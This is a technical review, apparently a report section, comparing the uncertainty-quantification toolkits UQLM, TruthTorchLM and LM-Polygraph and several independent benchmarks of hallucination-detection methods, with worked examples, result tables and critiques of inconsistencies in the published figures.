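LM-Polygraph was built mainly to compare uncertainty methods. Two other Python toolkits, UQLM and TruthTorchLM, implement many of the same methods, and each toolkit's developers have published their own tests. UQLM is for developers who want a confidence score next to each answer. TruthTorchLM also includes methods that go beyond uncertainty, such as searching the web for evidence.

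### UQLM

*UQLM* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) presents a package from the US healthcare company CVS Health. The package is for developers and small teams who don't specialize in AI research and need to spot false answers in a running system, where there is no reference answer to check against. All its scores are confidence scores from 0 to 1.

UQLM reaches models through LangChain, a library that gives chat models from many providers the same interface. The same code therefore works with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and with open models on the user's own computer. According to UQLM's *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, the toolkit's documentation page, the main families of methods are:

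- black-box scorers, which compare several answers to the same prompt and work with any model
- white-box scorers, which use token probabilities and mostly add no cost
- judges, which are one or more language models that rate the answer
- ensembles, which take a weighted average of any of these scores

"White-box" has a narrower meaning in UQLM than in LM-Polygraph. UQLM's white-box scorers use only token probabilities, not the model's internal states, which commercial services don't provide.

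Suppose a developer asks for the capital of France and requests five extra samples. UQLM returns a table with the answer and a column for each score. In the first case below, the main answer is "Paris" and the samples are "Paris" three times, "It's Paris" and "Lyon". In the second, the main answer is "Lyon" and the samples are "Paris" four times and "It's Paris". The scores follow the formulas in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2025), assuming that the NLI model gives a contradiction probability of 0.95 between Paris and Lyon and zero between "Paris" and "It's Paris".

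| Score | Main answer Paris | Main answer Lyon |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match (share of samples identical to the main answer) | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Non-contradiction (average over the samples) | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| Semantic entropy, converted to a confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Semantic entropy treats all six answers alike, so it can't show that the main answer differs from the rest. The `use_best` setting deals with this by returning an answer from the most probable group of meanings, which is Paris in both cases. This can improve accuracy, but turning it on changes which answers a test scores.

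For long texts, UQLM splits the answer into claims, scores each one against the other sampled answers and can rewrite the answer without the low-scoring claims. In an example from its documentation, UQLM keeps the claim that Queen Suthida of Thailand was born on June 3, 1978, which scores 0.95.

UQLM can also estimate whether a program is correct without running it. Two correct programs may look different, so comparing their text isn't enough. UQLM instead asks a language model whether two sampled programs would give the same output for every valid input. This doesn't help if all the samples contain the same bug.

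### Tuning an ensemble

An ensemble's confidence score is w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ, where the s values are the individual scores and the weights w are at least 0 and add up to 1. To tune the weights, the developer supplies questions with reference answers. UQLM runs the model on them, grades the answers, and searches for the weights with the best AUROC. It then picks the threshold with the best F1-score. It can also choose both together.

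Here is a small example with two scorers and equal weights:

| Answer | Scorer A | Scorer B | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| Right | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.70 |
| Wrong | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.50 |
| Wrong | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.45 |

Each scorer alone has an AUROC of 0.75, because each ranks one wrong answer above one right answer. The ensemble has an AUROC of 1, because the two scorers make different mistakes. If they made the same mistakes, averaging their scores would not raise the AUROC.

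But any weight for scorer A between about 0.15 and 0.83 also gives a perfect result on these four answers, so we can't tell from the tuning data whether 0.2 or 0.8 is better. If scorer B is useless on the next dataset, an ensemble that gives it a weight of 0.8 will do badly. More labelled answers narrow the choice of weights, but only for questions like the ones in the tuning set.

A scorer's performance can vary widely between datasets. Bouchard and Chauhan found that the lowest token probability in an answer was an excellent score on NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, but ranked near the bottom on the mathematics problems in GSM8K.

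If the developer doesn't supply a grading function, UQLM has the original model grade its own answers against the reference answers. If that model is also a judge in the ensemble, it may make the same mistakes in both roles, and tuning will then give the judge too much weight.

### What ensembles gain

In their April 2025 preprint, Bouchard and Chauhan tested GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro on 1,000 questions from each of six datasets, with 15 samples per question. The table gives F1-scores for Gemini. Each row except the last shows the best scorer of its kind for each dataset. CSQA and AI2-ARC are multiple-choice tests, PopQA has factual questions, and SVAMP has simple arithmetic problems.

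| | CSQA | AI2-ARC | NQ-Open | PopQA | GSM8K | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best black-box scorer | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Best white-box scorer | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.86 |
| Best judge | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| Ensemble | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.88 |

The ensemble beats the best single scorer only on GSM8K. It ties on two datasets and loses on three, though by more than 0.01 only on PopQA. The ensemble is still useful, because a developer doesn't know in advance which single scorer will be best. But the abstract's claim that it "typically surpasses its individual components" might suggest a stronger result.

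The judges did badly on SVAMP, where the best one had an F1-score of 0.60. Accepting every answer would give about 0.82, because Gemini got about 70% of these problems right. Both models were old when the preprint appeared, and Bouchard and Chauhan note that newer models may be better judges.

A related paper for the NeurIPS conference with the same main title, *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, gives more favourable results. Across four models and six datasets, the ensemble beat the best single scorer in 18 of 24 cases by AUROC and 16 of 24 by F1-score.

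*When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard, 2026) reports the most thorough test. It covers Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on nine datasets of short answers, long texts and code. Each dataset was split at random 25 times, with 70% for tuning and 30% for testing. Of the 32 combinations of model and dataset, the best ensemble had a higher AUROC than the best single scorer in 30 and the lowest calibration error in 29.

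Many of the ensemble's gains are small. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, its lead was 0.01 or 0.02 for each model. Chauhan and colleagues point out that they picked the best single scorer using the test results, which a developer couldn't do. But they apparently picked the best of four kinds of ensemble the same way, so the ensemble had the same advantage.

The UQLM documentation includes only one kind of ensemble, weighted averaging, which often needed only 100 to 200 labelled answers. On the OpenR1-Math set of mathematics problems, weighted averaging levelled off at an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.86, while a random forest, which combines many decision trees, reached 0.90 with both Gemini models. UQLM users may therefore see smaller gains than the best in the study.

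Chauhan and colleagues consider logistic regression the best all-round way to combine scores. The 2025 preprint had rejected it because most single scorers beat it. The two tests used different models, datasets and scorers, so it is hard to say why the results differ.

Chauhan and colleagues checked whether the gains carry over by tuning ensembles on one dataset and testing them on another from the same domain. For example, they moved from one set of mathematics problems to another, or from claims about rivers to claims about mushrooms. The ensemble still beat the best single scorer in 23 of 28 cases. This is good evidence that the gains hold when a developer's questions change only slightly. It doesn't show that an ensemble tuned on trivia would work on mathematics, which is where the rankings of single scorers change most.

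Ensembles of black-box scorers did nearly as well as full ensembles, but they need extra samples, which cost money. Combining several scores from the token probabilities of one answer helped little, probably because the scores have so much in common.

### TruthTorchLM

*TruthTorchLM* (Yaldiz, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) describes a library with more than 30 methods for predicting whether an output is true. The library is intended for researchers who develop such methods and for people who use them. Half of the paper's twelve authors were at the University of Southern California, and four worked at the bank Capital One.

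Many of the methods also appear in LM-Polygraph, but others use different evidence:

- LARS and SAPLMA learn from labelled answers. LARS uses token probabilities, and SAPLMA uses the model's internal states.
- GoogleSearchCheck looks for evidence on the web, and MiniCheck compares a statement with a document.
- MultiLLMCollab and CrossExamination have language models check an answer.

The library runs open models through Hugging Face's software and commercial ones through LiteLLM, which connects to many providers. Methods that need a model's internal states work only with open models.

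In the example in the *TruthTorchLM* documentation, the user also asks for the capital of France and picks three methods: a confidence score based on token probabilities, LARS, and SelfDetection, which asks the question in several ways. The library returns the answer with a "truth value" from each method, where a higher value means the answer is more likely to be true.

These values may have different scales. If the model gives the single token "Paris" a probability of 0.9, a method that returns the log-probability gives −0.11, while another may return a number between 0 and 1. The output also includes normalised values, but according to the documentation they are meaningless before calibration. In the example, calibration means running the model on 1,000 TriviaQA questions, having GPT-4o-mini grade the answers and fitting an isotonic curve, so the calibrated values reflect how often the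 model answers trivia questions correctly.

TruthTorchLM can also serve as a benchmark suite, because a single function runs the chosen methods on a dataset and returns AUROC, PRR and other metrics. Users can judge the correctness of answers by exact match, word overlap or a language model.

For long texts, the library splits the output into claims. It can turn each claim into questions and apply the ordinary methods to the answers, or check the claim directly. In one of the paper's examples, a biography of Andrew Shue, the library can score the correct claim that he is an actor separately from the false claim that he played Andrew Clark in *The Breakfast Club* (Emilio Estevez did). UQLM's developers found the question-based approach weak in their long-text study, so the direct check may be the better default.

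### TruthTorchLM's results

Yaldiz and colleagues tested 16 methods with Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini. They used 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and GSM8K, with a language model judging the answers. They also used biographies of 50 people and labeled the claims in them with SAFE, a program that checks each claim with Google searches. The table gives AUROCs for nine of the methods, with Llama's before GPT-4o-mini's.

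| Method | TriviaQA | GSM8K | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| LARS | 0.861 / 0.852 | 0.834 / 0.840 | 0.677 / 0.640 |
| SAPLMA | 0.850 / – | 0.815 / – | 0.651 / – |
| SAR | 0.804 / 0.835 | 0.768 / 0.764 | 0.674 / 0.671 |
| Eccentricity | 0.809 / 0.817 | 0.703 / 0.754 | 0.695 / 0.671 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.799 / 0.813 | 0.699 / 0.735 | 0.682 / 0.681 |
| P(True) | 0.727 / 0.772 | 0.654 / 0.833 | 0.670 / 0.658 |
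| Verbalized confidence | 0.759 / 0.836 | 0.579 / 0.652 | 0.698 / 0.717 |
| MultiLLMCollab | 0.632 / 0.778 | 0.689 / 0.933 | 0.681 / 0.671 |
| GoogleSearchCheck | 0.672 / 0.779 | – / – | – / – |

The two methods that learn from labelled answers perform best on short answers with Llama, and LARS also performs best on TriviaQA with GPT-4o-mini. The description of the experiment doesn't give the source of their training data. If the training questions came from TriviaQA and GSM8K, these results would overstate how well the methods work on a new task. Both methods perform worse than simpler ones on the biographies.

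MultiLLMCollab reaches an AUROC of 0.933 on GSM8K with GPT-4o-mini, the highest in the test, but only 0.689 with Llama. P(True) shows a similar gap. Perhaps checking a solution works well only if the model checking it is good at mathematics.

Web search did badly on TriviaQA, even though trivia answers should be easy to find online. With Llama, it did worse than every sample-diversity method in the table.

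With 1,000 answers, half of them right, an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.014, so SAR, eccentricity and semantic entropy are practically tied on TriviaQA with Llama. Yaldiz and colleagues name SAR as the best method there that needs no training. It has the highest PRR of these methods (0.679, against 0.645 for eccentricity), but eccentricity has a higher AUROC. The biography results cover 1,764 claims from Llama and 1,290 from GPT-4o-mini, but they are less certain than results from that many independent claims would be, because all the claims are about the same 50 people.

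### Comparison with LM-Polygraph

| | LM-Polygraph | UQLM | TruthTorchLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Comparing uncertainty methods | Scoring answers in working systems | Developing, comparing and using methods for predicting truth |
| Method families | Token probabilities, samples, density, attention, self-assessment | Token probabilities, samples, judges, ensembles | Token probabilities, samples, internal states, self-assessment, several models, documents |
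| Supervised methods | Density methods fitted to training examples | Ensembles tuned on graded answers | LARS and SAPLMA |
| Document checking | No | No | Web search and supplied documents |
| Benchmark data | Seven datasets for whole outputs, plus biographies in four languages | Users supply questions and reference answers for tuning | Built-in datasets such as TriviaQA, or the user's own |
| Long text | Claim-level scores, mostly from token probabilities | Claim-level scores from samples; can remove doubtful claims | Claim-level scores from questions or direct checks |
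| Code | No special methods in the published benchmark | Special methods for code | No special methods listed |
| Maintenance | Version 0.5.0; code changes up to May 2026 | Version 0.6.8, released in 2026 | Version 0.1.19, with documentation from November 2025 or later |

Yaldiz and colleagues call a method supervised if it needs separate training. By that definition, LM-Polygraph's density methods are supervised because they need training examples, so Yaldiz and colleagues are wrong to write that LM-Polygraph has no supervised methods.

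The statement is more accurate if "supervised" means learning from answers labelled right or wrong. The Mahalanobis distance learns what typical inputs look like, but it doesn't use such labels, and neither do later additions such as RAUQ, EigenScore and CoCoA. LM-Polygraph does use quality labels, but only to convert a method's raw scores into confidence.

SAPLMA and the Mahalanobis distance both use a model's internal states, but SAPLMA also learns from labelled answers. On TriviaQA, SAPLMA had a PRR of 0.73 with Llama 3 8B, while Vashurin and colleagues found a PRR of −0.14 for the Mahalanobis distance with both of their base models. The models and test conditions differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a developer with labelled answers should try a method that learns from them.

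Other packages have a narrower scope. Bouchard and colleagues, who develop a competing package, describe SelfCheckGPT, LangKit and NeMo Guardrails as tools with a few uncertainty methods. Ragas, DeepEval and similar tools compare an answer with a source text. They can help when a trusted document is available, but Bouchard and colleagues warn that they may approve an answer that merely repeats the wording of the prompt.

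### The same name for different scores

A method with the same name can give different results in different libraries. Semantic entropy has at least three versions. UQLM's black-box version counts the main answer along with the samples, while LM-Polygraph's uses only the samples. If the main answer is "Lyon" and all five samples are "Paris", counting only the samples gives an uncertainty of zero, the lowest possible. UQLM's version gives 0.45 nats, which it converts to a confidence of 0.75. TruthTorchLM's version and a second version in UQLM need token probabilities.

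LM-Polygraph and UQLM also compute token entropy differently. LM-Polygraph sums over the whole vocabulary at each step, while UQLM uses only the most probable tokens, which suits commercial services that return probabilities for only a few. If one token has a probability of 0.6 and 40 others have 0.01 each, the full entropy is 2.15 nats. The five most probable tokens give 0.49, or 0.32 after rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1. Using only the most probable tokens therefore misses most of the uncertainty when the model spreads much of its probability over many unlikely tokens.

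TruthTorchLM has two versions each of eccentricity and Deg. Following Lin and colleagues' distinction, one measures uncertainty about the question and the other measures confidence in a particular answer. The results table in Yaldiz and colleagues' paper lists only "Eccentricity", so readers can't tell which version produced the scores.

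## Where independent benchmarks agree and disagree

Three studies by researchers outside the LM-Polygraph team reach different conclusions about which uncertainty methods work best, but the conclusions can be compatible because they mostly answer different questions. Wang and Zhang found that no method wins everywhere. Ou and colleagues write that Deg and EigV "consistently outperform other UQ [uncertainty quantification] approaches". Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025) rate CoCoA as the most reliable of the four methods they compared in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*. The studies also report very different scores for the same method on the same dataset, and some of those differences probably come from the code.

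### Three designs

| | Hobelsberger and colleagues | Ou and colleagues | Wang and Zhang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | October 2025 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| Methods | Verbalized confidence, MSP, sample consistency, CoCoA | 21, of which 16 on direct answers | 24, all black-box |
| Models | Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | Qwen3 (1.7B and 4B), Llama 3.2 (1B and 3B), DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3 (4B and 30B), DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5-mini |
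| Datasets | BoolQ (yes/no questions), SQuAD 2.0, TriviaQA, GSM8K | TriviaQA, GSM8K, HumanEval | TriviaQA, HotpotQA, CoQA, TruthfulQA |
| Prompt | Short answers | Direct answers, then a second run with reasoning | Reasoning before the answer |
| Metrics | AUROC and ECE | Seven, averaged into one rank | AUROC, ECE and Brier score |

Wang and Zhang drew 500 questions from each dataset. Hobelsberger and colleagues also aimed for 500 with most methods, but kept only 310 for SQuAD after removing unanswerable questions. All three studies include TriviaQA, so it is the best dataset for comparing them directly. From here on, AUROC, ECE and Brier scores are on a scale of 0 to 100.

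### Best on average, but often beaten

SteerConf had the highest average AUROC on open-ended questions in Wang and Zhang's tests, at 82.6. It prompts the model with the same question several times, using wording that pushes it towards caution or confidence. It then multiplies the mean stated confidence by a factor for how stable that confidence is and by the share of answers that match the most common one. For example, if five prompts produce confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, and four of the five answers agree, the mean is 0.7, the stability factor is 0.83 and the share is 0.8. The final confidence is their product, 0.47.

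SteerConf came first in only five of the twelve combinations of model and dataset. A method that asks for candidate answers whose confidences sum to one, and repeats this over five samples, came first in four, and its average of 82.5 is practically tied with SteerConf's. DiNCo and two other sampled forms of verbalized confidence came first in one combination each. None of the 11 methods that only compare sampled answers came first in any.

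Deg and EigV have the highest average AUROC (63.5 each) in Ou and colleagues' tests on direct answers, taken over four open models and three datasets. But one or the other came first in only four of these twelve tests, all with Llama models. With Qwen3, the winner was always a method that asks the model to rate its own answer: P(True), verbalized confidence or BSDetector. The average AUROCs for each model family show how sharp the split is:

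| Method | Qwen3 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 64.4 | 50.2 |
| Verbalized confidence | 62.8 | 49.0 |
| MSP | 60.7 | 57.2 |
| Deg | 57.7 | 69.3 |
| EigV | 57.7 | 69.3 |
| Semantic entropy | 57.1 | 63.4 |

Deg and EigV therefore lead overall because of their results on the two Llama models. The overall ranking also leaves out DeepSeek-V3, on which BSDetector had the highest AUROC for two of the three datasets. "Consistently" overstates these results, which fit Wang and Zhang's conclusion that no method dominates.

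### The same methods in several suites

The next table lists the methods that appear in more than one suite. For Wang and Zhang, it gives each method's average AUROC and its rank among the 11 methods that compare samples. For Ou and colleagues, it gives the average AUROC on direct answers with the four open models and, where the order is clear, the rank among 16 methods.

| Method | Vashurin and colleagues | Wang and Zhang | Ou and colleagues | Hobelsberger and colleagues |
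|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | In the leading group for question answering | Not tested | 59.0, 8th | 67.3 to 84.1; first or tied for first on two of four datasets |
| Deg | First or tied for first on free-form questions with base models | 78.2, 2nd | 63.5, tied for 1st | 75.8 and 79.3 on two datasets, as "sample consistency" |
| EigV | Among the three best black-box methods | 77.6, 5th | 63.5, tied for 1st | Not tested |
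| Eccentricity | Among the three best black-box methods | 77.2, 7th | 39.2, last | Not tested |
| Semantic entropy | Level with Deg or behind it at every output length | 76.1, 10th | 60.2, 7th | Not tested |
| P(True) | Mostly no better than chance | Not tested | 57.3, 11th | Not tested |
| Verbalized confidence | Good on multiple choice, weaker on free-form questions | 69.8 to 77.1 from one answer, 79.0 to 82.5 from five | 55.9, in the lower half | 54.8 to 70.0 from one answer |

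Sample consistency is the average similarity over all pairs of sampled answers. It is nearly the same calculation as Deg but leaves out each answer's similarity to itself, so I treat the two as one method here.

Across the suites, Deg usually outperforms semantic entropy, the better-known method. Deg had the higher AUROC in 11 of 12 combinations in Wang and Zhang's tests and in 10 of 12 in Ou and colleagues' tests on direct answers. The gaps are mostly small, but they favor Deg too consistently to be easily explained by chance. This is likely because semantic entropy sorts answers into separate groups, while Deg can also use partial agreement between answers.

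Deg and EigV are close to interchangeable. Their AUROCs never differ by more than 0.2 points in Ou and colleagues' tests on direct answers. Wang and Zhang found larger gaps on TriviaQA, where Deg was 2.9 points ahead with Qwen3-4B but 3.1 points behind with DeepSeek-V3.2.

The benchmarks also agree that comparing chains of reasoning adds little. Ou and colleagues tested five methods designed for answers with reasoning. On TriviaQA with Qwen3-1.7B, their AUROCs were between 43 and 55, compared with 84.4 for Deg. The two such methods that Wang and Zhang tested on open-ended questions averaged 69.8 and 76.0, below Deg's 78.2. Wang and Zhang point out that two chains can support the same conclusion with different steps, so a method that compares steps strictly will count them as disagreeing even though their conclusions match.

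### Sequence probability on the same model and dataset

Two of the studies tested MSP on TriviaQA with a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. Hobelsberger and colleagues report an AUROC of 84.1, while Ou and colleagues report 59.7. Methods that compare samples show no such gap, with sample consistency scoring 79.3 in the first study and Deg scoring 83.6 in the second. The studies therefore disagree about MSP in particular, not about how hard this model's errors are to detect.

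The calibration scores suggest that MSP gave nearly every answer a confidence close to 0. Ou and colleagues report an ECE and a Brier score of 51.8 for MSP here. The two scores would be equal if nearly all the confidences were close to 0 and 51.8% of the answers were right, because each right answer would then count as a full error and each wrong answer as none. Confidences close to 1 would also make the scores equal, but on GSM8K the 1B model has an ECE and a Brier score of about 3.5 and got only a few percent of the problems right, so its confidences must be close to 0.

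A long text nearly always has a probability close to 0, which is rare for a short answer. The Llama models may have kept writing after they answered the question, as base models often do. MSP would then mostly measure the probability of the extra text. This would also explain why perplexity and mean token entropy, which average over all tokens, do just as badly (60.6 and 59.0). Hobelsberger and colleagues used the instruction-tuned version and asked for short answers.

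The same thing seems to happen when models reason first:

| Qwen3-4B on TriviaQA | Direct answer | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.7 | 65.4 |
| Perplexity | 82.1 | 63.8 |
| P(True) | 85.8 | 69.5 |
| Semantic entropy | 75.3 | 86.2 |
| Deg | 75.7 | 88.2 |

MSP leads Deg by 9 points on direct answers but trails it by 23 with reasoning. Ou and colleagues suggest that methods that compare samples benefit from the extra information in reasoning. This may explain why Deg rises, but it doesn't explain why MSP falls. With reasoning, MSP's ECE and Brier score are again nearly equal (44.1 and 43.8) and close to the model's accuracy of about 45%, so the probability probably covers the whole text, including every choice of wording in the reasoning.

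A developer could avoid this by adding up the log-probabilities of only the final answer's tokens. These results don't show how well that would work, because the answer's probability also depends on the reasoning before it. A model whose reasoning has led to the wrong city may give that city a probability close to 1. Since the results show that "MSP" can mean two very different measurements, a study needs to state which tokens it counted.

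LM-Polygraph's benchmark limits outputs to the typical length of the reference answers, which keeps most of this extra text out of the score. This may be one reason MSP looks stronger there.

### Eccentricity below chance

The clearest conflict in the table is over Eccentricity. On TriviaQA with a Qwen3 model of 4 billion parameters, Wang and Zhang report an AUROC of 80.9 for it, close to Deg's 83.7. Ou and colleagues report 33.8 on direct answers and 19.0 with reasoning. Chance would give 50, so a score of 19.0 means the method separates right and wrong answers quite well but ranks them in the wrong order.

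Its results mirror those of Deg. In all 15 tests on direct answers, eccentricity is below 50 whenever Deg is above it, and above 50 whenever Deg is below it:

| Model and dataset | Deg | Eccentricity | 100 minus eccentricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, TriviaQA | 83.6 | 26.1 | 73.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, TriviaQA | 75.7 | 33.8 | 66.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3, GSM8K | 68.5 | 38.8 | 61.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, GSM8K | 45.7 | 54.0 | 46.0 |
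| DeepSeek-V3, HumanEval | 41.5 | 55.4 | 44.6 |

A real weakness of the method would probably not produce this pattern. One possible cause is a reversed sign. Eccentricity rises with disagreement, so code that treated it as confidence would reverse every ranking. Reversing the result for Qwen3-4B with reasoning would give 81.0, almost the same as Wang and Zhang's 80.9, which also comes from answers with reasoning (though from a different version of the model). An error in the formula or the rescaling might have a similar effect. Only the code can show the cause, and until someone checks it, eccentricity's last place is not evidence against the method.

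### Asking the model

Vashurin and colleagues suspected that P(True) failed in their tests because the models were small, with 7 and 12 billion parameters. Ou and colleagues' results suggest that size is probably not the only reason. P(True) had the highest AUROC of all 16 methods (85.8) on direct answers to TriviaQA from Qwen3-4B, which is smaller than both of those models. With Llama 3.2 3B it scored 48.7, slightly worse than chance. How a model was trained seems to matter at least as much as its size, though size may still matter within a family, since P(True) scored 65.0 on TriviaQA with a smaller Qwen3 model.

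The studies disagree more about verbalized confidence. In Hobelsberger and colleagues' tests, having the model state its confidence once was the worst method on every dataset. On GSM8K, the average stated confidence was 98.8%, although only 65% of the answers were right. Scores this uniform can hardly separate right answers from wrong ones, and the AUROC was only 54.8. Wang and Zhang found an average AUROC of 72.2 with a similar prompt, and 77.1 with a prompt that makes the model divide its confidence among several candidate answers. Their models are mostly larger and newer, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the prompts.

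Repeating the question usually helps, but not always. In Wang and Zhang's tests, using five samples raised the average AUROC of all four kinds of verbalized confidence by 5 to 9 points. Hobelsberger and colleagues saw gains of about 15 to 23 points on SQuAD and GSM8K, but small losses on TriviaQA.

Part of this may come from how the studies combine the samples, which can change both the answer and its confidence. Hobelsberger and colleagues take the most common answer and divide its total confidence by the total for all answers. Wang and Zhang average the confidences of answers with the same meaning and choose the group with the highest average. Suppose three samples answer Paris with a confidence of 0.7 each and two answer Lyon with 0.9 each. The first rule returns Paris with a confidence of 2.1/3.9 = 0.54, while the second, read literally, returns Lyon with 0.9.

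### Mathematics without working

On GSM8K, Ou and colleagues first had the models answer without writing out any steps. Very few of the answers were right, so the order of the methods is mostly noise. Allowing Qwen3-1.7B to reason changed everything:

| Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K | Direct answer | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers right | About 2% | About 70% |
| BSDetector | 34.7 | 92.7 |
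| EigV | 45.7 | 88.5 |
| Deg | 45.7 | 88.4 |
| Semantic entropy | 45.9 | 74.2 |
| MSP | 47.3 | 70.8 |
| P(True) | 37.5 | 69.1 |
| Typical margin of error | 3 to 5 | 1 to 2 |

BSDetector had the lowest AUROC of all 16 methods on direct answers and the highest with reasoning. Only the result with reasoning is useful for choosing a method, because 98% of the direct answers were wrong and a system with that error rate would not be deployed.

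Ou and colleagues conclude from the direct answers that uncertainty is harder to measure in mathematics, because PR-AUC and AUARC were lower there than on the other datasets. But their PR-AUC measures how well a method picks out right answers, so a random ranking scores about 2 out of 100 when 2% of the answers are right. AUARC is also low when accuracy is low. The low values show that these models are bad at mathematics when they answer without working through the problem, but are weak evidence of how well the uncertainty methods perform.

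MSP came second to Deg and EigV in Ou and colleagues' overall ranking, although its average AUROC puts it only eighth. Its calibration scores help explain the difference. MSP gave nearly every direct answer from the Llama models a confidence close to 0, and nearly all of those answers were wrong, so its calibration scores were excellent. With the 1B model, for example, its ECE was 3.6, compared with 38.1 for EigV.

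### Numbers that cannot both be right

Some of Ou and colleagues' calibration scores are mathematically inconsistent. A Brier score averages squared errors, so it cannot be smaller than the square of the ECE when both use the same confidences. For an ECE of 38.1 (0.381 on a scale of 0 to 1), the Brier score must be at least 0.145.

| Method, model and dataset | ECE | Lowest possible Brier score | Reported Brier score |
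|---|---|---|---|
| EigV, Llama 3.2 1B, GSM8K | 38.1 | 14.5 | 7.0 |
| EigV, Llama 3.2 3B, GSM8K | 41.4 | 17.2 | 11.7 |
| Eccentricity, Qwen3-1.7B, GSM8K | 42.6 | 18.2 | 2.9 |

In both EigV rows, the reported Brier score is identical to Deg's. This may be a copying error, or the two metrics may have used scores on different scales. On TriviaQA, Deg and EigV also have the same Brier score, 17.18, with the same margin of error, for both Llama models, which is unlikely to happen by chance with two different models.

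These problems affect the calibration scores, and therefore the overall ranking, but not AUROC. Deg and EigV still lead on AUROC with the Llama models. NumSet, which counts the different meanings among the samples, has an average AUROC of 63.4, almost the same as Deg and EigV. It ranks below them overall because of the other metrics, some of which are doubtful.

The results on HumanEval with DeepSeek-V3 also look wrong. Judging by the reported scores, the model solved only about a third of the programming problems, while the far smaller Qwen3-4B solved 67%. Perhaps the test program rejected correct code because DeepSeek-V3 had added explanations around it. Six of the seven uncertainty methods scored below chance, between 41 and 45, and wrong labels could easily cause this even if the methods were good. Ou and colleagues instead take the low scores as a sign that uncertainty methods work less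 well on this model's code.

### LM-Polygraph's code in an outside study

Hobelsberger and colleagues come closest to rerunning one suite's methods in another setting, because they used the LM-Polygraph package for MSP and CoCoA. Their study is therefore a useful test of CoCoA, which LM-Polygraph's own developers proposed. CoCoA multiplies the negative log-probability of an answer by the answer's average dissimilarity to ten other samples, so an answer gets a high uncertainty score only if it has a low probability and differs from the other samples.

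The table gives AUROC, followed by ECE. The samples for sample consistency come from separate calls to the model.

| Dataset | Verbalized, one answer | Sample consistency | MSP | CoCoA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 64.6 / 18.3 | – | 67.3 / 20.3 | 68.7 / 16.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 57.3 / 12.4 | 75.8 / 14.9 | 83.6 / 12.2 | 84.4 / 6.2 |
| TriviaQA | 70.0 / 30.9 | 79.3 / 13.4 | 84.1 / 14.7 | 84.1 / 16.7 |
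| GSM8K | 54.8 / 33.5 | – | 83.8 / 10.4 | 78.6 / 8.1 |

With 500 answers, an AUROC of 84 has a standard error of nearly 2 points, so CoCoA's leads over MSP on BoolQ and SQuAD are too small to be evidence that it ranks answers better. On GSM8K, MSP is 5 points ahead. The multiplication may be part of the reason, because if all the samples repeat the same wrong number, CoCoA's uncertainty is close to zero even when the model gave that number a low probability.

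CoCoA does better on calibration, with the lowest ECE on SQuAD and GSM8K, but MSP and sample consistency are both better calibrated on TriviaQA. For ranking short answers with this model, I see little reason in these results to generate ten extra samples.

The comparison with sample consistency is harder to interpret because the methods scored different answers. On TriviaQA, 61% of the answers scored by MSP and CoCoA were correct, compared with 51% of those scored by sample consistency. The difference in AUROC between MSP and sample consistency may therefore be partly due to the different answers.

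The calibration results also depend on how Hobelsberger and colleagues rescaled the scores. They scaled linearly, with zero confidence at the 98th percentile of uncertainty rather than at the maximum, so each answer's confidence depends on the other answers in the test. Accepting only answers with a CoCoA confidence above 0.8 raised accuracy on TriviaQA from 61% to 87% and kept 53% of the answers. A developer can't simply reuse the 0.8 threshold, because new questions would produce a different scale.

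They also varied two settings that other suites usually fix, including temperature. The best temperature for verbalized confidence with five samples depended on the dataset, and most of the gains in AUROC came between temperatures of 0.6 and 0.8, below the 1.0 that Wang and Zhang used.

The other setting was whether to request five answers in one call or in five separate calls. This changed the AUROC of verbalized confidence by about 3 points on average, though neither option was consistently better. A 3-point difference is larger than the gap Wang and Zhang found between the best and worst of 11 methods when they scored the same set of answers with each (average AUROCs of 78.3 and 75.6). For sample consistency, Hobelsberger and colleagues' figures show a higher ECE with a single call on both SQuAD (18.6 against 14.9) and TriviaQA (16.2 against 13.4). This contradicts their written conclusion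 that a single call gives better calibration.

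## How the choice of models and datasets changes the winner

LM-Polygraph's overall ranking for question answering averages results from four datasets, one of which, MMLU, is multiple choice. Leaving out MMLU changes which method comes first. The choice of models can also change the winner, and most of the published white-box results come from two small base models.

### The ranking with and without MMLU

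The table shows mean PRRs for six methods. Vashurin and colleagues reported the averages over all four datasets. The other averages were calculated for this report from the paper's rounded scores, so differences of 0.01 are not meaningful.

| Method | Stable LM, all four | Stable LM, no MMLU | Stable LM, CoQA and TriviaQA | Mistral, all four | Mistral, no MMLU | Mistral, CoQA and TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
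| MSP | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| CCP | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| HUQ-MD | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
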